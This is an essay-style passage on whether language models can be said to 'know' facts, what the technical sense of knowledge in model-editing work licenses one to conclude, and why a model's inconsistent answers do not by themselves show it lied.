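One can deny that models literally know things without lowering the standards for what they write. *The Polite Liar* (2025) holds that models have no beliefs but still judges their outputs as claims to knowledge. If a model with no access to tracking data writes that a package will arrive on Tuesday, its assertion is unjustified, whatever is happening inside it.

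But "know" is hard to turn into a technical term. Hannon notes in *Knowledge, Concept of* that it's among the ten most common verbs in English, and that people use it more than any other term to evaluate what someone believes or understands. They rely on it when deciding whom to trust. Researchers can slip back into this ordinary meaning. Just before giving their definition, Wang and colleagues describe knowledge as an awareness of facts and a kind of contact with reality, but a program can fill in a blank correctly without having either.

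In the technical sense, "the model knows that Starmer is Prime Minister" means only that it gives this answer to a certain range of prompts. We can use that to predict its answers to similar prompts. We can't conclude

- that Starmer is Prime Minister, because models pass the same tests with false facts;
- that the model is reliable about politics in general, because the edit would have worked with any name;
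- that it will stop naming Starmer when he leaves office;
- that the reasons it gives are the reasons for its answer.

The technical sense of "know" doesn't support accusations of lying either. Deception means *knowingly* misleading someone, as Smolin and Wilder point out. If a model "knows" that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris only in the sense that it usually completes a sentence that way, then saying "Rome" on another occasion is inconsistent, but showing that it was a lie would take further evidence.

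Someone deciding whether to rely on an edited model should therefore find out where its edits came from and how often that source has been wrong. If the edits came from a newsroom, for example, its record of corrections would be more useful than the model's score on paraphrased prompts.
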